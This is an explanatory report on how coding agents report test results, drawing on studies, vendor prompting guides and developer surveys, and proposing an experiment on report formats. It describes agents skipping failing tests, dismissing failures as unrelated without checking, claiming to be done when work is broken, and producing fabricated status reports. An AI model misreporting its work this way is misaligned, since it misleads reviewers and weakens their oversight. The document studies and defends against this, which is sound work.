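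The sample report is only an illustration. In Sion and April's study, the verifiers worked directly from the specification and produced no contracts or assurance reports. The study covered three small Python services, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the builder, wrote the programs and its own tests. Other instances of the model, acting as verifiers, then wrote more tests without seeing the builder's conversation. The researchers had prepared versions of the services with 46 known faults. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of them on average, while the verifier that first worked from the specification and then read the code detected 95.4%. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another provider, also detected 85.1%.

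The results on release decisions are less encouraging. The rule blocked any program that failed a test in the evidence. All 15 programs were correct, so every block was a mistake. The rule blocked none of them when the evidence was the builder's own tests, but 14 when it was the more thorough Claude verifier's tests.

Most of these blocks came from a bug in the researchers' test harness. The harness called every test function without arguments, so parametrized tests failed on any program, including the reference version. Once those tests ran properly, the verifier's tests blocked 8 of the 15 programs. The valid tests alone blocked 2, and in both cases they required behavior that the specification left open.

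No faulty program reached this stage, so the study can't show how often the rule would stop one. It also didn't test whether people make better decisions with an assurance report than with ordinary CI results, which Sion and April say would require a user study.

The harness bug supports one feature of the 412-test report, its separate counts for failures, errors and not-reached tests. Sion and April conclude that the software running the tests should reject evidence it can't execute instead of reporting it as a failure, and separate counts serve the same purpose. Showing the reasons also helps. In one run, the builder correctly replied that the failures were errors in the verifier's own test functions.

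### Other ways to report gaps

An overall rating can work if missing evidence lowers it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes such a scheme for whole AI systems. Each stage of a system's development gets a rating from 1 to 4, and the lowest becomes the overall rating. If the assessors lack the access to rate any part of a stage, that stage gets a 1, and so does the whole system.

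This is better than an average, in which many good results can outweigh a missing one. But it would work poorly for the 412-test project, because the 38 slow tests would give every local run the lowest rating, 1, and reviewers would learn nothing from it.

A report can also cite evidence that readers can't get. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents may do, ties its test evidence to an exact commit, gives a hash for it, and reports the numerator and denominator of its code coverage. However, Git was set to ignore the raw test reports, so they are missing from the published version and outsiders can't audit the individual assertions. `run-3.json` would also be missing if the project's settings excluded it and the agent didn't attach it separately.

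### What vendors and projects ask for

Vendors' instructions cover parts of the report. In its guide for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the agent to check each claim against a tool result and to report failures with their output. It adds, "if a step was skipped, say that". Anthropic says this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its testing, even on tasks designed to elicit them, but the guide gives no figures. An agent could follow most of the instruction and still leave out runs 1 and 2.

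Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the final message may cover only the last step of a long task, and recommends a closing recap that makes sense on its own. It also tells the agent to "say exactly what you left out and why" if part of the work is blocked.

A sample project file in Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* includes the rule "never skip or delete a failing test" and an instruction to paste the output. The rule would have prohibited the new skip in the example, but pasting the output of run 3 wouldn't have revealed the flaky tests.

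OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) shows that the instructions for codex-1, an early OpenAI coding model, required it to run all of a project's listed checks after the last code change. The testing section of its final message had to cite the relevant lines of terminal output. But OpenAI's *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, a prompt for a later model in the command-line version of Codex, prohibits such citations because the program can't display them.

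OpenAI's *Best practices* advises users to define what "done" means and to have Codex run the relevant checks and confirm the result. It doesn't prescribe a format for reporting skipped or rerun tests.

Projects' own instructions vary more. Those in *sparrow-cli 0.10.0*, a Rust package, are among the closest to requiring a run history. They tell the agent to report the command and the counts and, if it fixed a failure, to show the results before and after, "not just the final green". They also tell it not to treat a skipped run as proof that a feature works.

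By contrast, *Test Execution Rule* tells agents to keep successful results simple and to write "All tests passed ({count} tests in {time}s)". For run 3, an agent could give the count as 345, 374 or 412, and none of these would show that tests were skipped. *Verification before completion* allows an agent to write "All tests pass" once it has shown the test output. Its example output includes a total, 47 of 47, but "All tests pass" would be just as misleading next to the output of run 3.

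Pull requests often have a heading for tests, and some projects require AI-assisted ones to list the test commands and results. But the heading alone doesn't guarantee a detailed report. In *chore*, a change to OpenAI's Codex project, Hurd (2026) filled the "Testing" section with one ticked box, "Tested locally, much faster". That was probably enough for a small edit to the project's instructions for agents, but the same box could appear under any change.

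Agents often don't follow written rules. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contribution rules of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and gave four models 500 tasks. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. When they had to find the rules themselves, they followed 36% to 40% of the rules on pull request and release metadata, depending on the agent software. When all the rules were in a local file, they followed 52% to 59%.

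These models were mostly smaller or cheaper than the best available, and human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the checks they sampled, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a project that wants a complete report probably shouldn't rely on asking for one.

### Filling in the form without checking

A fixed form could make this worse. An agent that has to fill in the "Flaky" and "Status changed" fields may learn to write "none" every time, and a completed form looks more trustworthy than a vague sentence.

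The best protection is to have a script fill in every field it can. This would suit OpenAI's repositories for its software development kits, where, according to OpenAI, one set of instructions has the agent run the required tests and another has it draft the pull request description. The agent could save the test results, and a script could insert them into the description.

The checks also need to run every time. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes instructions in a project file as advisory and warns that agents ignore rules when the file gets too long. Claude Code runs scripts called hooks automatically at set points, so they don't depend on the agent remembering. A hook can reject an incomplete report and keep the agent working, but Claude Code lets the agent finish after eight consecutive rejections, so CI should run the same checks.

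Readers need the command log to check whether the agent followed rules about process, such as running the tests before committing, because the final code doesn't show this. Dang and colleagues found that 50.3% of the violations in otherwise successful tasks were in the agent's actions rather than in what it submitted.

An agent could still write "Cause not found" without having looked for the cause. But the history gives the reader a clue, since the agent added the skip marker right after run 2 and never ran the refund test again.

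### Finding the line that matters

The other worry is that people skim, and in a 20-line report they could miss the line about the refund test. *Report Verification Honestly*, a developer's guide to handing over work, warns that "Long logs can bury the useful signal" and recommends a summary with only the necessary failure details. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.1 limits the final message to 10 lines by default but allows more when the detail is important.

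For most changes, people should therefore see the three-line version first, with the full report in an attached file. The short version should follow Anthropic's advice on brevity and leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, so it can omit the Windows skips but must include the refund test.

Shortening the report gives more weight to the verdict, which the agent writes. A script should reject "Ready" if any test passed on the starting commit, failed during the task and is now skipped. The script can also add that test's name to the first line.

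## How readers use test reports

Shortening a report helps only if readers act on what remains. Researchers have asked developers how they check agents' work and watched a few do it, but these studies seldom looked specifically at test reports. They suggest that developers glance at test results, tend to trust passing ones, and rarely check how the results were produced.

### What developers say they check

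For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers by video for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The interviewer asked what each person did before, during and after an agent's run, without defining oversight for them.

Participants rarely followed an agent's log while it worked. They did most of their checking after it had finished, using shortcuts to save time. Two of these shortcuts affect how people read test reports.

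One approach was to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. A participant asked agents to run the tests and show the results because reading results is easier than reading code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a black box and let AI rewrite it at will. Several participants added that this depends on the quality of the tests. It also depends on whether the tests ran, since even a good test can't catch a bug if the agent skips it.

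The other shortcut was eyeballing. One developer skimmed the agent's reasoning, work and closing summary, and was satisfied that it "did the right thing based on what it said". A reader who judges the agent by its own account is unlikely to notice a skipped test that the agent never mentions.

One participant, however, read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and would probably have noticed the skip marker in the example.

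The interviews show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets for AI use. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, so a quick look was easier to justify than it would be after an agent had worked unattended for a day.

For rough frequencies, there is a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, from August and September 2026. Respondents could choose several ways in which they review code written by agents:

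| Review practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or CI | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

So fewer people rely on tests than the interviews might suggest. People who inspect diffs could find a new skip marker, but a one-line marker with a sensible reason looks very plausible and may be easy to miss. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

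Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would not see a failed run that appears only in the agent's command log. Respondents gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing more often than in any other activity (53%), and 12% supervised testing closely.

Of these developers, 41% often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. But knowing about problems didn't go with greater care in approving the actions agents asked to take. Among respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Approving an action is different from reading a test report, so this is only weak evidence that a general warning such as "check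 test claims carefully" would achieve little.

Respondents who inspected diffs approved actions without a close look less often for four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The name of a skipped test could do the same for a report's reader.

The survey measures what people say they do, and its sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondent finished implausibly fast.

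### Tests that people don't open and lists that they skim

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports what programmers did with tests that an agent had written for them. Aporia is an experimental assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a design before it writes code. It keeps the answers in a list called the Decision Bank and generates a small test suite for each decision. Fourteen programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with Claude Code, which used the same model. Both tasks added features to a website for managing academic conferences.

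The researchers expected participants to check the code with the test suites, and made this easy by collapsing the tests in the editor and putting a short description above each one. But 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests from either assistant. One said it was very useful that Aporia generated tests, but that they "didn't really use them."

The same people kept returning to the Decision Bank to look for conflicts between decisions and to remind themselves what they had chosen, and three of them edited it. On a five-point scale, they gave the Decision Bank an average of 4.4 and the test suites 3.3. Kasibatla and colleagues attributed the difference to "skimmability", since a reader could take in the list at a glance but had to study the tests.

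If this carries over to test reports, reviewers will read a three-line summary and some headings, but few will read the names of all 67 tests that didn't plainly pass. The names can still be useful, since five participants who didn't study Aporia's tests used the names and descriptions to decide what to try by hand on the website.

The study also comes close to comparing formats. After each task, participants described from memory how their program behaved, for example which users could see which parts of a submitted paper. The researchers compared these descriptions with the code. Of the rules participants described after using Aporia, 4.7% conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the paper's PDF.

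This can't be credited to the list alone. Aporia also asked many more questions, and its users made about three times as many decisions, so they had thought harder about the design before they saw any code. The descriptions were also about the program's behavior, not its test results.

Some readers have no test suite for an agent to report on. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts by researchers who had used AI for a programming task. About half (52.8%) described running the code to see if it worked, 19.4% described reading it, and 2.0% described having a colleague check it. Only 14 accounts (2.8%) mentioned a test suite. The true share may be slightly higher, because the study counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer clearly meant automated tests.

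Most of these people used ChatGPT, nearly all were in the United States, and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool, so they are a poor guide to how software teams read pull requests. But they do show that a fixed test report won't suit everyone. For a researcher who wants a plotting script, "There are no automated tests. I ran the script once on the sample file" is more useful than a report listing eight categories with a zero in each.

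O'Brien and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their evaluation of the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Asking people whether a new report format makes them feel confident would therefore reveal little about whether they notice more.

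### How much a green result predicts

Trusting passing tests would be harmless if they nearly always meant the code was correct. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten coding agents on 73 tasks. Each task follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages, and the agent builds each stage on its own earlier code. At the end of each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests to check the new behavior. The agent saw neither the tests nor their results.

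The agents' last test command was green in 73.8% of stages. The table shows how often the hidden tests for the new behavior passed.

| Stages | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| All | 50.4% |
| Ended on a green test run | 52.7% |
| Ended on a red test run | 45.2% |
| Ended green, previous stage had passed | 71.3% |
| Ended green, previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

Learning that a stage ended green raises the estimated chance that it is correct by only 2.3 percentage points, from 50.4% to 52.7%. The increase is small because agents ended on a green run almost as often in incorrect stages (about 70%, or 0.738 × 0.473 / 0.496) as in correct ones (about 77%, or 0.738 × 0.527 / 0.504).

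The state of the earlier code made a far larger difference. However, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, so a reader of its report would not have learned about the error.

Failing test runs were also uninformative, in their case because agents usually dismissed the failures without checking whether they were new. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the agent called the failure unrelated or already present in 321. It had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321. A report that compares each test's status with a baseline run would supply this check.

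These tasks were difficult, and nobody corrected the agents between stages, so passing results are probably more informative in everyday work. They were more informative in *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which covers ordinary bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The researchers looked at the first passing test run in each of 893 attempts by one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and checked whether the code at that moment would have passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

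| What the agent had run | Share of attempts | Hidden tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 28% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only its own script | 5% | 40% |
| Unclear | 22% | 30% |

Patches were more often correct when the agent ran the right test file, but more than a quarter of those patches were still wrong. The benchmark adds its hidden tests to the file only when it scores the patch, so the agent had run an earlier version whose tests didn't check the behavior in question.

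### Why a complete report can't close this gap

Even if the agent in the 412-test example had skipped nothing and had reported, completely and truthfully, "412 of 412 tests passed, first run, no reruns", the new code could still be wrong in places that no test checks.

Existing tests often miss lines that coding agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) ran the test suites of projects that had merged pull requests from coding agents and recorded which of the changed lines the tests executed. The existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines, so every existing test could pass even if those lines were wrong.

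Half of the agents' pull requests that changed program code (50.4%) had no test changes. Among the merged Python pull requests that did, the agent's tests raised the average share of changed lines executed from 24.8% to 34.5%, but 77.5% of these pull requests showed no improvement. In most of those without improvement, the agent had added tests that ran other code. Lines that handle errors were the least tested. In both languages, more than 80% of those in try and catch blocks never ran.

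The exact percentages are uncertain because Dipongkor and colleagues could build and measure only 34 of the 55 Python projects they selected. They also left out projects with fewer than ten pull requests from agents.

A project can add this information to its report with a coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test. For a change of 100 executable lines at the Python average, the entry might read:

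```
Changed lines executed by tests: 27 of 100
```

A reviewer then knows that 73 lines need reading. Even with this line in the report, a reviewer can miss a problem, because a test can execute code without checking the result. In the 412-test example, `test_semicolon_file` runs `load_rows`, gets no rows back and passes.

When AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users. If the agent mistakenly thinks refunds should round down, it will write code that rounds down and a test that expects a rounded-down amount, and the test will pass despite the error.

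FeatureArc examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 cases, the specification explicitly stated the first thing that the hidden test expected and the code got wrong. In another 12, the specification implied it. The agents had tested the right topics with the wrong expected answers, or had missed a case.

A report could count existing tests separately from tests the agent wrote during the task, for example "345 passed: 342 from before this change, 3 written in this task". The existing tests are stronger evidence that old features still work, while the new ones mainly show that the code does what the agent intended.

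The four reporting conventions are still useful because they show whether the project's tests ran and what happened, which a reader must know before judging what the tests prove. But a reader who treats passing tests as a guarantee may trust "412 of 412" even more than "all tests pass", although the same new lines are untested in both cases.

### What people infer from missing information

In theory, readers could protect themselves against omissions by assuming the worst. An agent that skipped no tests loses nothing by writing "0 skipped". If every such agent did so, a report without a skip count would mean the agent had skipped something. An agent with one skip would then do better to report it, since readers would otherwise assume there were more. The same reasoning would apply to agents with two skips, then three, until only those with the most skips left out the count, a process economists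 call unraveling.

The argument holds only if readers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, but many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

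Reviewers of pull requests are probably in a worse position than the players in the game, who knew that a number existed and that the other person might want to hide it. Someone who reads "all tests pass" may not think of deselected tests at all, and most agents that leave them out aren't trying to hide anything. Reviewers also rarely get feedback, because a skipped test seldom causes a visible problem soon after the merge.

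A fixed set of fields helps readers notice omissions without having to suspect them. If every report in a project has a line for skipped tests, a report without one looks unfinished, even to someone skimming.

### When the reader is a program

Many pull requests are subject to a merge rule, a setting that prevents anyone from merging a change until certain CI jobs succeed. Typically, a test job runs the test command, and its result depends on the command's exit code. Run 3 in the 412-test example returned 0, so the rule would accept it despite its 22 skips.

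Whole jobs can go unnoticed in a similar way when they are skipped. If a condition in the workflow file skips a job, GitHub reports that job as successful, and the merge can go ahead even if the job was required. But if a filter on file paths skips the entire workflow, the required check stays pending and blocks the merge.

GitHub counts a skipped job as a success, so a pull request can satisfy its merge rule even when tests have failed. Suppose a project runs its unit, slow and integration tests as three jobs, and its merge rule requires only a fourth job, `all-tests`, which waits for the other three. If the slow tests fail, GitHub by default skips `all-tests` because it depends on them, and the skipped job satisfies the merge rule.

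The project can prevent this by making the last job run every time and fail unless all three results are good:

```yaml
all-tests:
  needs: [unit, slow, integration]
  if: always()
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  steps:
    - run: exit 1
      if: >-
        contains(needs.*.result, 'failure') ||
        contains(needs.*.result, 'cancelled') ||
        contains(needs.*.result, 'skipped')
```

This job still won't detect a skipped test inside a job that succeeds, so the merge rule also has to require the comparison with a baseline run.

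*Done, But Still Working* shows that relying on a weaker signal can reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. The paper simulates rules that end an agent's run and submit its code as soon as a check passes. With a rule that waited for the project's own tests to pass, Qwen3.6-27B in one agent program solved at most 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks than when it was allowed to finish. With a rule that also accepted any Python script that exited with code 0 and printed no errors, it solved 8.7 points fewer.

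Language models can also read test results, and they can err in the other direction by rejecting good patches. In the same study, a second copy of the model received the bug report, the patch, and the command and output of a passing test, then decided whether to submit the patch. Of 272 patches that would have passed the hidden tests, it held back 160 for more work. At that rate, a merge rule based on its decisions would delay more than half of the good changes.

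### An experiment that would compare formats

None of these studies compared the decisions reviewers made when shown the same test results in different formats, so they provide no direct evidence that a total, a list of skips or a note about reruns leads to better decisions. The Aporia study comes closest, but it changed several things at once.

A direct test could use real pull requests with omissions planted in them. Each type of omission would correspond to one feature of the report:

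| What the summary leaves out | Feature that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent deselected 38 tests, one of which fails | Total number of tests |
| The agent skipped a test that its change had broken | List of new skips |
| A new timing error made a test fail, and it passed on a rerun | Note about reruns |

Each of the three features can be present or absent, which gives eight formats, from "all tests pass" to a report with all three. Every reviewer would see several formats, each with a different pull request, and every pull request would appear in every format across the experiment. This would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the change's difficulty.

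Reviewers should also have the diff and a passing CI result, as they would at work. Otherwise, the experiment would exaggerate the report's value by removing other ways to find the problem. Reviewers shouldn't know that the study is about testing, and they need a realistic time limit.

Some pull requests must be sound, with a few old skips that don't matter. Without them, a format that made people reject everything would look perfect. For each pull request, the reviewer would approve it or request changes, and give a reason. The researchers would record four results:

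- The detection rate is the share of planted omissions that reviewers identified or asked about.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that reviewers refused to approve.
- The review time shows what any improvement costs.
- A record of which files and sections people opened shows whether they read the full list or only the summary.

*Position* offers a way to combine the first two. It defines verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's judgment of an agent's output and the correct judgment. With accuracy as the measure of agreement, this is the share of reviews that reach the right decision. The following invented numbers are for 60 pull requests with a planted omission and 40 sound ones:

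| | Faulty changes stopped | Sound changes approved | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | 15 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 53% |
| All three features | 45 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 79% |
| A reviewer who rejects everything | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% |

The last row shows why agreement alone isn't enough. The reviewer who rejects everything has higher agreement than the readers of "all tests pass" but is useless to the project.

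The experiment would need more people than the 14 in the Aporia study. Suppose a feature raises the detection rate for its type of omission from 40% to 60%. For an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews needed with the feature, and again without it, is about:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95
```

That makes 190 reviews for each type of omission. If each person reviews two pull requests of each type and four sound ones, the experiment needs 95 reviewers for about 80 minutes each, at eight minutes per review. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% would take 385 reviewers. Both figures treat all reviews as independent, which isn't quite true because some people are more careful than others. Recruiting and screening this many developers online would probably be a large part of the work, given how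 many submissions Wu and colleagues had to discard.

Another group could receive a report with every field filled in, but with "none" wrongly entered for new skips. If these reviewers caught fewer of the skips than people who had read only "all tests pass", the form would be giving reviewers unwarranted confidence in the report.
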